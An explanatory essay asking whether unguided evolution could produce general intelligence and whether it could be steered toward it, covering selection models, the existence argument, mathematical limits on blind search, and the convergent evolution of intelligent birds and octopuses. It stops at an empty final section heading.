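# Can evolution without a goal produce general intelligence, and can it be aimed at one?

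## A process with no aim and an outcome someone wants

Natural selection is the process by which inherited differences in survival and reproduction change a population over many generations. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced it in 1858, and biologists have since used it to explain how complex organs, and eventually human brains, could arise without a designer. Computer scientists took an interest because if an unguided process produced human intelligence once, a similar process might produce it again on a computer, and engineers might get there sooner by giving the process a target. Evidence that an unguided process could work on a computer is often weak evidence that a target would speed it up, and vice versa.

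### How selection works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells Darwin's example of wolves. Some wolves have longer legs than others, and long-legged parents tend to have long-legged pups. Prey is scarce, so not every wolf lives to breed. Long-legged wolves run faster, so they starve less often and leave more young. A larger share of the next generation therefore has long legs, and the cycle repeats. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they do so.

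The conditions have to hold for the same parents. The philosopher Samir Okasha pointed out that a trait can be associated with having many offspring on average, and be inherited on average, and still fail to spread. This happens if the parents with many offspring are the ones whose offspring do not resemble them.

Nothing in the cycle refers to a later result, and the simplest model of it makes this plain. Take a gene with two versions, A and a. Let p be the share of A in the present generation and q the share of a, so that p + q = 1. Let w₂, w₁ and w₀ be the fitness of animals that carry two, one and no copies of A. The share of A in the next generation is then

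p′ = (w₂p² + w₁pq) / (w₂p² + 2w₁pq + w₀q²)

Every term on the right-hand side describes the current generation. If A starts at 10 percent and the three fitness values are 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, A rises to about 10.9 percent after one generation and about 11.8 percent after two. The formula has no term for where the population will be in a thousand generations, or for what A might do in combination with a mutation that has not happened yet. If the animals with a single copy of A do best, the population settles into a stable mixture of the two versions and stops changing.

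Many such steps in a row can still build something intricate. Darwin saw the vertebrate eye as a hard case for his theory, but it could have begun as a light-sensitive patch and improved through many rounds of selection. A slightly better patch spread because the animals that had it left more offspring at the time, not because it would eventually lead to an eye.

Darwin also compared the process to animal breeding, but the comparison is limited because a pigeon breeder has a bird in mind and picks the parents accordingly. Goal-free evolution is variation, inheritance and selection without a breeder or a score set by a designer, so only survival and reproduction determine what persists.

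### Two meanings of fitness

"Fitness" has nearly opposite meanings in biology and computing. Biologists use it for reproductive success, and critics have long complained that if the fittest organisms are by definition the ones that leave the most offspring, "survival of the fittest" is an empty phrase. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology answer that fitness is a probabilistic tendency, so a very fit animal can die childless through bad luck, just as a fragile glass may never break.

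Even so, the tendency is hard to express as one number. The philosopher Robert Brandon compared an organism that has two offspring every year with one that alternates between one and three. The averages are equal, but over each two-year cycle the steady line multiplies by four and the alternating line only by three. So variation in offspring number also matters, and though it hurts here, it helps in some circumstances. Brandon concluded that no one can write the full formula without knowing the details of the particular case. Biologists have to work out fitness from organisms and their surroundings, and cannot set it themselves.

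A fitness function is a scoring rule that a designer writes to decide which candidates in an artificial evolution reproduce. Eiben and Smith, in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, explain that fitness in nature is a result of selection and reproduction, whereas in an evolutionary algorithm it comes first and drives them. In their example, a computer searches for a formula that fits a set of data. It holds 100 candidate formulas and scores each one by its prediction error, with lower error giving higher fitness. It draws 50 parents, giving fitter candidates better odds, and pairs them at random. Each pair swaps pieces to make two offspring, which then undergo random changes. The 50 parents and 50 offspring form the next generation.

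Evolutionary search works well when a designer can express the desired result as a number. Engineers used it to design an antenna for NASA's ST5 spacecraft, and the program produced many odd structures that an expert would be unlikely to draw.

Running evolution on a computer does not by itself give it a goal. The International Society for Artificial Life distinguishes software worlds with explicit fitness from those with implicit fitness. With explicit fitness, the program copies individuals according to an assigned score. With implicit fitness, people choose the rules that determine when an individual reproduces, but they don't score individuals and only count who left the most descendants.

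### General intelligence as a target

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across most domains humans can handle. Definitions differ slightly. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, require performance that matches or exceeds that of humans in virtually all domains of interest, and add that an exact match is unlikely because software was already far ahead in many fields. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, uses "as smart or smarter than humans" and declines to define the term further.

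Some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single property. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, takes this doubt seriously and shows that much of the argument about machine intelligence still holds if we consider particular capacities, such as programming or some kind of reasoning, and ask how they are related. The definition above doesn't assume a single underlying quantity either, since it requires only breadth.

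Breadth of this kind looks like a very narrow target to a designer, because almost everything that survives lacks it. Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates of 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus) alive today, against fewer than 10¹⁰ humans. Bacteria reproduce well without brains. Among animals that have brains, a better one can be a disadvantage because it burns energy and can delay maturity, and in a deadly environment the animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Shulman and Bostrom write that evolution "was not aiming at this outcome". Humans singled out general intelligence afterwards because they had it and cared about it.

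How hard it is for evolution to reach general intelligence depends on how many workable designs exist and whether small improvements lead to them, neither of which anyone can observe directly. Evolution may easily reach a rare design if each small step toward it is an improvement, but common designs may be hard to reach if the steps in between bring no benefit.

### From Turing's child machine to the existence argument

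The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) brought evolution into the discussion of machine intelligence almost as an aside. He wanted a program that could pass for a person in written conversation, and he guessed it would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people could write that much in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker method, and suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it, rather than programming an adult's.

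Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would build one, try to teach it, then build another and compare. He likened this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution because survival is a slow way to measure an advantage, and because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can think of a change that would fix it, while evolution has only random mutations.

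The last of Turing's three correspondences, however, replaces natural selection, which has no aim, with an experimenter's judgment, which has one. This is much closer to a fitness function than to goal-free evolution, and his reasons for expecting the process to be fast depend on this substitution.

Turing also noticed a limit on teaching by reward and punishment. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. He therefore also wanted a language in which the teacher could tell the machine things.

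A quarter of a century later, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) used evolution as evidence in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, arguing that if something has evolved in nature, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. He reasoned that the number of ways to assemble a device grows exponentially with the number of its parts, so neither evolution nor engineering can find a complicated device in one step. Both have to build in stages, as evolution did from proteins to cells to organs to animals, and the total effort then grows only in proportion to the number of stages. On this argument, whatever exists in nature must have been reachable in manageable stages.

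Moravec compared machine intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and people had mostly lacked the power for it. He estimated that computers were about a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at the things it does best. The analogy is a good argument that human-level machine intelligence is possible, but a weaker one that it is easy to reach, since flight evolved several times on Earth and human-level intelligence only once.

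Chalmers gave the argument its standard form. Its two premises are that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution produced it, we can produce human-level artificial intelligence before long, which he loosely defines as within centuries. The second premise rests on the idea that evolution worked without any prior intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to do it much faster. Chalmers specifies that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously", but he allows that the argument could still fail if evolution needed an enormously complex history that nobody could duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck.

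The argument is most vulnerable to the possibility that evolution was lucky. Shulman and Bostrom add a step that the short version skips, which is that if evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was not extremely hard for it. They also separate two uses of the argument. One treats evolution's success as a sign that the problem is fairly easy, and trusts engineers to solve it by some method of their own. The other proposes to run evolution again on fast computers. They observe that the appeal to engineers can make evolution superfluous, because anyone optimistic enough about human ingenuity would expect success even on problems that blind evolution could hardly ever solve. Both uses also face a difficulty with the added step, because any evolved observer will find that evolution succeeded on its planet, however rarely it succeeds elsewhere.

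### Will it get there, and can anyone aim it?

The existence argument conflates two questions. One is whether evolution without a goal is likely to reach general intelligence, given time and reasonable conditions. The other is whether a designer who wants general intelligence can build that goal into an evolutionary process.

The two questions can have different answers. Evolution without a goal might produce general intelligence on most planets with life and still be useless to an engineer, who cannot wait a billion years and does not know which conditions mattered. Or it might almost never produce general intelligence unaided and still respond well to steering, as it did when people bred wolves into dachshunds, a form no wild population was evolving toward.

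Steering evolution is difficult in its own right because the outcome a designer wants, which may be impossible to write down, can differ from the selection rule that decides which candidates persist. Only the rule affects the population. The rule for an antenna can nearly match the intended outcome, but for general intelligence the designer would have to score candidates on how they handle problems that nobody has thought to list.

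### How the AI systems of 2026 came about

In December 2026 the strongest AI systems are large language models, which are networks with vast numbers of adjustable values. They take in and produce text and, in many cases, other media, and they have a wide range of abilities. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the model advanced the frontier in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving, and improved at novel mathematical and scientific reasoning. The way such systems are made does not make them a second case, after evolution, of a simple process that stumbled on general ability.

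Engineers train these networks by gradient descent. A program measures how far the network's output is from the wanted output, calculates which small change to each adjustable value would reduce the difference, makes all the changes at once and repeats. During pre-training, the long first phase, the wanted output is typically the next fragment of an existing text. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

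The developers' 2026 documents describe these ingredients. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists public information from the internet, data from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated. It says its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. OpenAI attributes better behaviour in the later GPT-6 Astra to changes ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Its summary of Astra's training content, published under the European Union's AI Act, includes private collections of text, images, video and audio. Anthropic trained Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (material generated by software). For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) reports sources in languages from English and Chinese to Basque and Breton, and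 mentions reinforcement learning.

A stated measure of error or reward guided the adjustments to all of these systems throughout, so none of them came from a population that lived, bred and died without a score. Much of the data also came from people, so the models learned from the recorded output of minds that evolution had already produced. Their success supports Chalmers's conclusion, and he listed machine learning among the possible routes to it, but it is almost no evidence of how often blind variation and survival would produce general intelligence from scratch.

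Language models are more informative about whether evolution can be aimed at general intelligence. Human writing gives them far more information than a teacher could convey through rewards alone, much as Turing meant language to do for his child machine. A designer who starts an evolutionary process from simple replicators has no such channel and can steer only through the rule that decides which of them reproduce.

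## What mathematics says about the reach of blind selection

Suppose only one 20-letter sequence from a four-letter alphabet does some useful job. There are 4²⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.1 × 10¹², so drawing whole sequences at random takes about a trillion draws on average to find the right one.

Now suppose the process starts from a single random sequence, in which about 5 letters will be right by luck and 15 wrong. Each trial picks a position at random, swaps its letter for one of the other three, and keeps the swap only if it makes a wrong letter right. When k letters are still wrong, a trial succeeds with probability k/20 × 1/3 = k/60, so the next success takes 60/k trials on average. The waits from 15 wrong letters down to none add up to

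60 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/15) ≈ 199

About 200 trials are enough, where random drawing needed a trillion.

### The weasel program

Richard Dawkins made this contrast famous in 1986 with a program that turned random letters into a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, calculates the search times for the line's 23 letters. At one guess per second, random guessing would take about 10²⁵ years, while a search that kept its correct letters would take about ten minutes, even if it had to find them in one fixed order.

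The whole gain comes from the score. The program counts how many letters in each string match the finished phrase, which someone had to supply beforehand. A string with 12 correct letters therefore beats one with 11, although both are gibberish. Nature has no such score, so a stretch of DNA that matches a useful sequence at 12 positions out of 20 gives its owner no advantage over one that matches at 11, unless the partial sequence already does something.

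Arthur replies to the complaint that the program has a goal built in. He writes that nobody who uses it claims that natural selection looks for a particular target, and that the program addresses how long something as unlikely as an eye would take to evolve from a light-sensitive membrane. That is a fair defence, but it assumes that a route of small improvements exists. Arthur's own example is the puzzle of turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. This takes four changes if any string is allowed, but five if every intermediate must be a real word (HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL). For other pairs of words, there may be no route at all under that rule. Allowing only one order would raise the 200 trials in the first example to just 900, so a narrow route is still fast if one exists.

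### Flat ground around a target

Biologists picture the possible genotypes as a landscape in which neighbours differ by one mutation and height represents fitness. In the weasel program, fitness rises toward the target from every starting point. *There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) analyses a version that keeps every correct letter and picks again at random for every wrong one in each round. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the target's length, and the paper's formula gives about 27 rounds for a gene of 1,000 DNA letters.

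Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, studied how a population reaches a target region of sequences when selection doesn't guide it there. A sequence either performs the required function or doesn't, and all sequences outside the target region are equally fit, so the population drifts among them at random. It reproduces asexually, and mutations are so rare that each one spreads through the population or dies out before the next appears. Any sequence that differs from a central one in no more than a fraction c of its positions counts as a success. For sequences of 100 letters and c = 1/10, about 10¹⁸ sequences qualify.

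The result turns on whether c reaches three quarters. If a fraction d of the letters is wrong, the next mutation repairs one with probability d/3 and spoils one with probability 1 − d. These are equal at d = 3/4, which is also how far a typical random sequence lies from the centre. Closer in than that, mutations carry the population away more often than they bring it nearer. In their supplement, *Detailed proofs for "The time scale of evolutionary innovation"*, the team gives these average waiting times, in steps:

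| Length of sequence | c = 1/3 | c = 1/2 | c = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 letters | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 7.4 × 10⁷ | 183 |
| 1,000 letters | 5.9 × 10¹⁷⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁶⁵ | 2,666 |

In the first two columns, the time grows exponentially, so doubling the length roughly squares the time. In the last column, it grows polynomially, so doubling the length multiplies the time by only a modest factor. An average bacterial gene has about 1,000 letters, and life on Earth has had time for at most about 10¹⁴ bacterial generations. Even 10²⁴ separate searches running over that whole period would have less than one chance in 10²⁶ of reaching the 1,000-letter target with c = 1/2.

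A fitness slope around the target helps only if it starts far enough away. If selection rewards partial matches only within some distance smaller than three quarters, the population must first drift to the foot of the slope, which takes exponentially long regardless of the slope's shape. The weasel program avoids this problem because its slope covers the entire space.

Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that real evolution escapes it by repeatedly starting close to the target, which they call a regeneration process. Gene duplication, for example, can keep producing spare copies of a working gene, each k mutations away from some new function. Many copies are needed because most drift away from the target. For a gene of L letters, a mutation brings a copy one step closer with probability at least 1/(4L), so k such steps in a row have a probability of at least 1/(4L)ᵏ, and L × (4L)ᵏ starts make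 success almost certain. With 1,000 letters and two mutations to go, that is 1.6 × 10¹⁰ starts, which is feasible for bacteria.

In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Wilke (2014) argued that the long waits follow from the wide flat valleys that the model assumes, and that the regeneration process drops this assumption. In his view, Chatterjee et al.'s paper therefore amounts to the tautology that evolution succeeds where the landscape allows it to. He also argued that observation contradicts the exponential times, citing an estimate that 18 human protein-coding genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

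Wilke is right that no theorem can show that real landscapes are flat, but the calculation still shows how much the starting point matters. To be found, a new function has to be very common or close to something that already works, and adding more searchers hardly makes up for distance. For the evolution of intelligence, the relevant distance is therefore from some earlier nervous system, not from random DNA.

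### What selection can learn from totals

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist, asked which behaviours can evolve, rather than which sequences. In Valiant (2009), *Evolvability*, an organism meets combinations of n conditions, each of them on or off, and for every combination x there is a best response f(x), which is either +1 or −1. The organism's actual response is r(x). If D(x) is how often each combination occurs, the organism's performance is

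Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

where the sum runs over all combinations. A perfect organism scores 1, and one that responds at random scores about 0.

Selection acts only on this total. Each generation tries a limited number of mutants and tests each on a limited number of experiences. If a mutant does measurably better, it takes over. Otherwise, the population keeps its present form or moves to one that does about as well. Valiant calls a class of ideal functions evolvable if this process can get arbitrarily close to any function in the class from any starting point, and if the population size and the numbers of experiences and generations it needs grow only polynomially with n and the required accuracy.

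Some useful rules pass this test. One example is "respond only if conditions 1, 2 and 3 all hold". If all combinations of conditions are equally common, an organism that always responds is wrong seven times out of eight. Requiring even an irrelevant condition, such as condition 4, cuts its error rate to one half, because it responds less often. Adding the three real conditions cuts errors further, and dropping condition 4 then removes the rest. A beneficial step is therefore available at every stage. Valiant proved this for every rule of this type, but only where all combinations are equally common. He left open whether any significant class of rules can evolve under every distribution.

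Parity rules fail the test. A parity rule has the form "respond if an odd number of the conditions in a set hold", and evolution has to find the set. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all combinations, so when all combinations are equally common, every wrong rule scores 0. A rule with 19 of the 20 relevant conditions does no better than one with none. With 20 conditions to choose from, there are about a million possible sets, and each further condition doubles the number. Valiant's result holds for any way of encoding the rules in genes.

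Parity is nevertheless easy to learn from individual cases. Each case gives an equation, and about as many independent equations as there are conditions are enough to identify the set. Natural selection cannot use this evidence, because survival depends on the total over many experiences. Turing's pupil was similarly limited to the information in its rewards. Everything evolvable in Valiant's sense is also learnable from examples, but the reverse is false. According to *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions*, Vitaly Feldman later showed that the evolvable classes are exactly those that a learner could master by proposing guesses and being told only how well each performs. An engineer who has examples of the right answers therefore gives up information by using evolution.

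Valiant's account still allows complex mechanisms to evolve. Once some simple rules exist, their outputs can act as conditions for a second layer of rules, and so on to any depth, provided that each layer is beneficial when it appears. He calls this "evolvable target pursuit". The targets are short-term and come from the environment and from what has already evolved, so nothing has to represent the final result. He expects this process to produce organisms with many small, identifiable modules.

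### Peaks that take too long to climb

Even when an uphill route exists, a population may need too long to climb it. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, showed that epistasis can keep a population from soon reaching a local peak, meaning a genotype that no single mutation improves. Epistasis means that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. Biologists had commonly assumed that populations reach local peaks quickly.

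Kaznatcheev used a standard model with n genes, in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own version and the versions of K other genes. If K is 0, the landscape is smooth and any uphill path reaches the single peak in at most n steps. If K is 2 or more, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is wrong, no evolutionary process can quickly find a local peak on all such landscapes, even with sex, large mutations or neutral drift. Kaznatcheev also describes single-peak landscapes where a path of fewer than n steps leads to the peak from any starting point, but a population that takes uphill steps at random reaches it only after a time that grows roughly as the exponential of the cube root of n.

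*Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (Kaznatcheev, *Genetics*, 2019), the later and fuller version, reaches a less gloomy conclusion. A population that cannot reach a peak does not run out of improvements. The gains shrink slowly, and evolution can go on indefinitely even though the number of genotypes is finite. Kaznatcheev suggests the evolution of complex organisms for which learning is costly as one possible hard landscape in nature.

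These are worst-case results for an environment that never changes, and nobody knows how common hard landscapes are. By 2013 biologists had mapped only tiny ones. Half of the twelve studies that Kaznatcheev reviewed covered four or five genetic sites, and the largest measured 418 of the 512 combinations of nine sites. Later models give different results. *Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs* analyses microbes that grow more slowly when they are more resistant to a drug. Their landscape has many peaks, but at drug concentrations where some mutants outgrow the original type, the original type can reach every peak by uphill steps. On the complex random landscapes in *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit*, a population probably ends on a local peak that is not the highest. It may later leave that peak, since *How far can you go?*, a 2026 review of protein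 landscapes, describes how mutations with little effect on fitness can lead a population away from one.

### Information gained per generation

The physicist David MacKay estimated how quickly selection can add information to a genome. His model genome has G bits, each with one good setting, and fitness is the number of good settings. The better half of each generation survives. With mutation alone, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. With sex, the limit rises to the order of √G bits, because recombination can combine good settings from two parents in one child. For a genome of 100 million bits, that is about 10,000 bits per generation.

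MacKay's fitness measure counts matches, so every added match raises fitness, a convenient assumption it shares with the weasel program. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022) tests his model against an innovation that needs 40 bits of new information and raises fitness by 20 percent. The 20-letter sequence earlier in this section also contains 40 bits. If only the complete innovation raises fitness, almost no realistic population will ever contain an individual that has it. Suppose instead that the innovation comes in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2 percent. The right variant starts out in one individual in 16 and takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population, when the next stage can begin. Ten stages take about 1,300 generations, for a rate of roughly 0.03 bits per generation, not counting the time needed for the variants to arise.

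For the same large genome with sexual reproduction, the two estimates differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, almost entirely because of whether genes can improve at the same time or only one after another. We cannot use either estimate to date the arrival of intelligence, because nobody knows how many bits of new genetic information it took.

### What "no free lunch" rules out

The no-free-lunch theorems, whose best-known versions are by David Wolpert and William Macready, show that every search method, including random guessing, does equally well when averaged over all possible landscapes. For example, if there are three genotypes and each is either fit or unfit, there are eight possible landscapes. The first genotype a search examines is fit on four of them. The second is the first success on two others, the third is the first success on one, and on the last landscape no genotype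 is fit. Changing the order of the search doesn't change these numbers, and the same holds for larger spaces.

William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design, used the theorems to argue that evolution cannot outperform random search. The usual answer, which Wilke repeats, is that evolution doesn't have to work on all possible landscapes. On most of them, knowing the fitness of a genotype doesn't help predict the fitness of its neighbours. Biological landscapes tend to be smoother, since a small mutation often leaves most of an organism working as before.

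The theorems rule out a search method that is better than the rest on every problem. A method does well when it suits the landscape, so a designer who knows nothing about the landscape has no mathematical reason to expect an evolutionary algorithm to succeed. The theorems don't rule out general intelligence, which only has to cope with the domains that humans can handle, not every logically possible problem.

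### From target sequences to general intelligence

Each of these results fixes something in advance, whether a sequence, an ideal function or a landscape. General intelligence may correspond to an enormous number of different genomes, and this weakens the argument from long waiting times, though by less than one might expect. Chatterjee and colleagues also considered m targets scattered at random, with selection reaching out to a fraction c around each. The average wait is then at least

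exp(2(3/4 − c)²L) / m

For 1,000 letters and c = 1/2, the numerator is about 2 × 10⁵⁴. Lowering this minimum to 10¹⁴ generations takes more than 10⁴⁰ targets, which is a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁶⁰² sequences of that length. So a huge number of solutions can still be too sparse to find by drift. Chatterjee and colleagues accept that some functions may be common enough to turn up in random sequences, as when chemists isolated a new RNA enzyme from a random pool, but they doubt that this works for long sequences.

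Targets scattered at random are also a poor model of how brains evolved. *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* criticises the idea of search through a fixed space, because major innovations create new spaces. Animal genomes are about twice as large as those of their single-celled ancestors, with new kinds of proteins and new regulatory circuits. The paper suggests that social learning opened up new spaces as well. A waiting time calculated for a sequence of fixed length does not describe a process that changes the sequence's length and uses.

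General intelligence need not be a fitness peak, so Kaznatcheev's results are less of an obstacle than they first appear. A population could become able to learn across most domains while still far from the best genotype in its neighbourhood. Valiant's layers bear more directly on the main difficulty, which is whether each intermediate step increases fitness. If slight improvements in memory, planning and communication each do so, selection can build them one upon another. If they increase fitness only in combination, the problem begins to resemble parity, and selection cannot favour any of them until the combination happens to occur.

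The intermediate stages toward general intelligence are not guaranteed to improve fitness. Arthur stresses that cumulative selection favours complexity only where it helps something to persist, citing cave fish that became fitter by losing their sight. Brains also require a lot of resources, as Shulman and Bostrom pointed out. The theorems take the shape of the fitness landscape as given, so we have to look to the animal record to learn whether the intermediate stages were a net benefit in many lineages or only in ours.

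The mathematics is more discouraging for a designer. The weasel program is fast because its author already knew the target phrase and could score every partial match correctly. Nobody has an equivalent target or scoring rule for general intelligence, and selecting on a score that misjudges early forms can steadily raise the score while leading the population away from the goal.

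## Whether intelligence evolves repeatedly in living things

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to some distant point, erasing everything that happened afterwards, and letting it run again. He thought that even a million replays would probably not produce humans again: "I doubt that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again." He regretted that nobody could do the experiment.

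Living animals offer a partial substitute for rerunning evolution. Their lineages have evolved separately for up to hundreds of millions of years, and if several of them became intelligent independently, the benefits of the intermediate stages must have outweighed their drawbacks more than once. Biologists have also run small replays of evolution in the laboratory, with bacteria and fish.

### Gould's tape and Conway Morris's destinations

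Blount, Lenski and Losos point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018) that Gould described his experiment in two ways. In one, the replay starts from exactly the same state, and the question is whether chance events such as mutations would change the outcome. In the other, a small detail is different at the start, and the question is how much follows from it. Gould's term "contingency" covers both unpredictability from a fixed start and dependence on earlier events that need not have happened. He accepted that natural selection operates throughout, but he did not think it would bring diverging histories back together.

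Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, thinks intelligence largely does evolve repeatedly. He accepts Darwin's mechanism but argues that few designs work, so lineages keep arriving at the same ones: "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited." His main evidence is convergent evolution, the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages. By his count in *Evolution* (2010), flight evolved at least twice and perhaps four times among the theropods, the dinosaur group that includes birds. One single-celled parasite has the segments and attachment structures of a tapeworm. He concludes that "something very like a human" was bound to evolve.

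He also argues that the parts of a complex system often exist long before the system does. Sponges have no nerves, but they have many of the proteins that nerve cells use to receive signals. Acetylcholine, which carries signals between animal nerve cells, also occurs in plants, and the growing tip of a bamboo shoot can contain 80 times as much of it as a rat's brain. On this evidence, the first nervous system was not a great leap, but the evidence doesn't show whether a large brain would later be worth having.

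Blount and colleagues object that a list of convergences doesn't show how often convergence failed to happen. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times, but nobody knows how many other predators lived in similar conditions and never evolved them. It is just as easy to list forms that evolved only once, and their list includes the platypus, chameleons, elephants, octopuses and hominins (humans and their extinct relatives). They also point to New Zealand, which had no native ground-dwelling mammals except a partly ground-dwelling bat. Evolution there produced flightless parrots, moas and giant snails, but little that resembles wildlife elsewhere.

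Some of this disagreement is about how narrowly to describe the outcome. Gould was talking about something like *Homo sapiens*, and the list of one-offs consists of whole body plans. General intelligence is a capacity that could in principle belong to animals with very different bodies, such as birds or octopuses. Elephants and octopuses may each have evolved only once, yet both are among the usual examples of intelligence evolving repeatedly.

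### Clever animals on distant branches

Octopuses unscrew jar lids, solve puzzles, escape from aquarium tanks and carry shells as shields. Their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small, worm-like animal. Corvids, the family of crows and ravens, are more closely related to us. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, ravens plan for the future, crows count and use tools, and the last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like creature that lived 320 million years ago. Elephants are closer still, since their line separated from ours roughly 100 million years ago.

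Octopuses are much better evidence than elephants that evolution can reach clever behaviour from a different starting point. An octopus has little in common with us beyond the nerve cell. An elephant inherited the neocortex, the six-layered outer part of the mammalian brain that handles much of our reasoning, from the same early mammals as we did, and only its later enlargement was independent.

Birds have no layered neocortex, and anatomists long took this to mean that their behaviour was mostly reflex. But Onur Güntürkün, who studies brain structure at Ruhr University Bochum, says that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much the same things as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found that the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), a region of the bird brain, has circuits resembling those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited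 these circuits from their common ancestor. Luis Puelles, an anatomist in Murcia, later compared embryos and found that the DVR and the neocortex grow from different parts of the pallium, a brain region that all vertebrates have. He concluded that the two had evolved separately.

### What birds and mammals evolved separately

Two papers published in *Science* in February 2025 combined these approaches. Both teams measured which genes were active in individual cells, so they could compare neurons in the adult brain and trace how those neurons had developed.

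Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and their colleagues followed the pallium in chicken, mouse and gecko embryos, recording when each kind of neuron formed and where it ended up. The adult circuits looked alike, but the neurons of the neocortex and the DVR had formed at different times, in a different order and in different places. Ikerbasque's *Birds have developed complex brains independently of mammals* reports that the neurons that process sensory information also used different sets of genes in birds and mammals. The team concluded that these circuits evolved convergently.

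The other team, led by Bastienne Zaremba and Henrik Kaessmann at Heidelberg together with García-Moreno, made an atlas of cell types in the bird pallium and compared it with those of mice and lizards. Inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other neurons, had changed little since the common ancestor. Most excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, had evolved in new ways in each group. A few excitatory types matched, including some that resemble neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

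Zaremba's team also found that bird neurons from different parts of the embryo can mature into the same type of cell. This weakens the argument from embryos, because neurons that originate in different places aren't necessarily different types of cell. The differences in gene activity are better evidence for separate evolution.

Birds and mammals certainly share some of their inheritance. In a third study, Nikolai Hecker and Niklas Kempynck used deep learning to compare the DNA that controls brain development, and found that humans, mice and chickens have some of the same control sequences for the neocortex or DVR. A comparison of turtles and geckos, *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, concludes that the last common ancestor of reptiles, birds and mammals probably already had all the subdivisions of the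 pallium. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons* sets out an older hypothesis that this ancestor also had several of the neuron types now found in particular layers of the neocortex. The 2025 results count against this for most excitatory neurons. Specialists still disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was closer to the truth, and García-Moreno says both were right.

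Birds and mammals therefore built similar circuits separately, but they started with much the same materials. This fits Blount and colleagues' finding, in both nature and the laboratory, that closely related lineages evolve in similar ways more often than distant ones. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, thinks there are limited ways to make an intelligent brain within the vertebrates, while outside them "it's a wild west". The bird results are good evidence that intelligence evolves repeatedly once there are vertebrates, but much weaker evidence about a planet where vertebrates never appeared.

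### The gap between a crow and a person

None of these animals has the breadth that general intelligence requires, and some of their most impressive abilities are very narrow. Chickadees remember where they hid tens of thousands of seeds, but this memory may not help them with anything else. Crows and ravens are stronger evidence because they do well at several unrelated tasks. However, animals that behave similarly can have nervous systems that differ greatly in how much further they could develop. For instance, a flying bird has to keep its head light, which limits the size of its brain, and nobody knows whether a larger octopus nervous system could support language or mathematics.

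Human-level ability has appeared only once, in a lineage that we can't treat as a random sample because we belong to it. The step from clever animal to human may be very unlikely, in which case the repeated evolution of clever animals is little evidence of how often evolution reaches human-level ability. Or the step may be fairly likely but slow, and our lineage happened to take it first. The intelligence of crows and octopuses is consistent with both explanations, so we can't use it to choose between them.

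Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, considered Gould's claim to assess how predictable an evolutionary search for artificial intelligence would be. They called the evidence nuanced and drew no firm conclusion. The 2025 brain studies have since strengthened the case that intelligence evolves repeatedly up to about the level of a crow, but the evidence above that level remains thin.

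### Twelve flasks of bacteria

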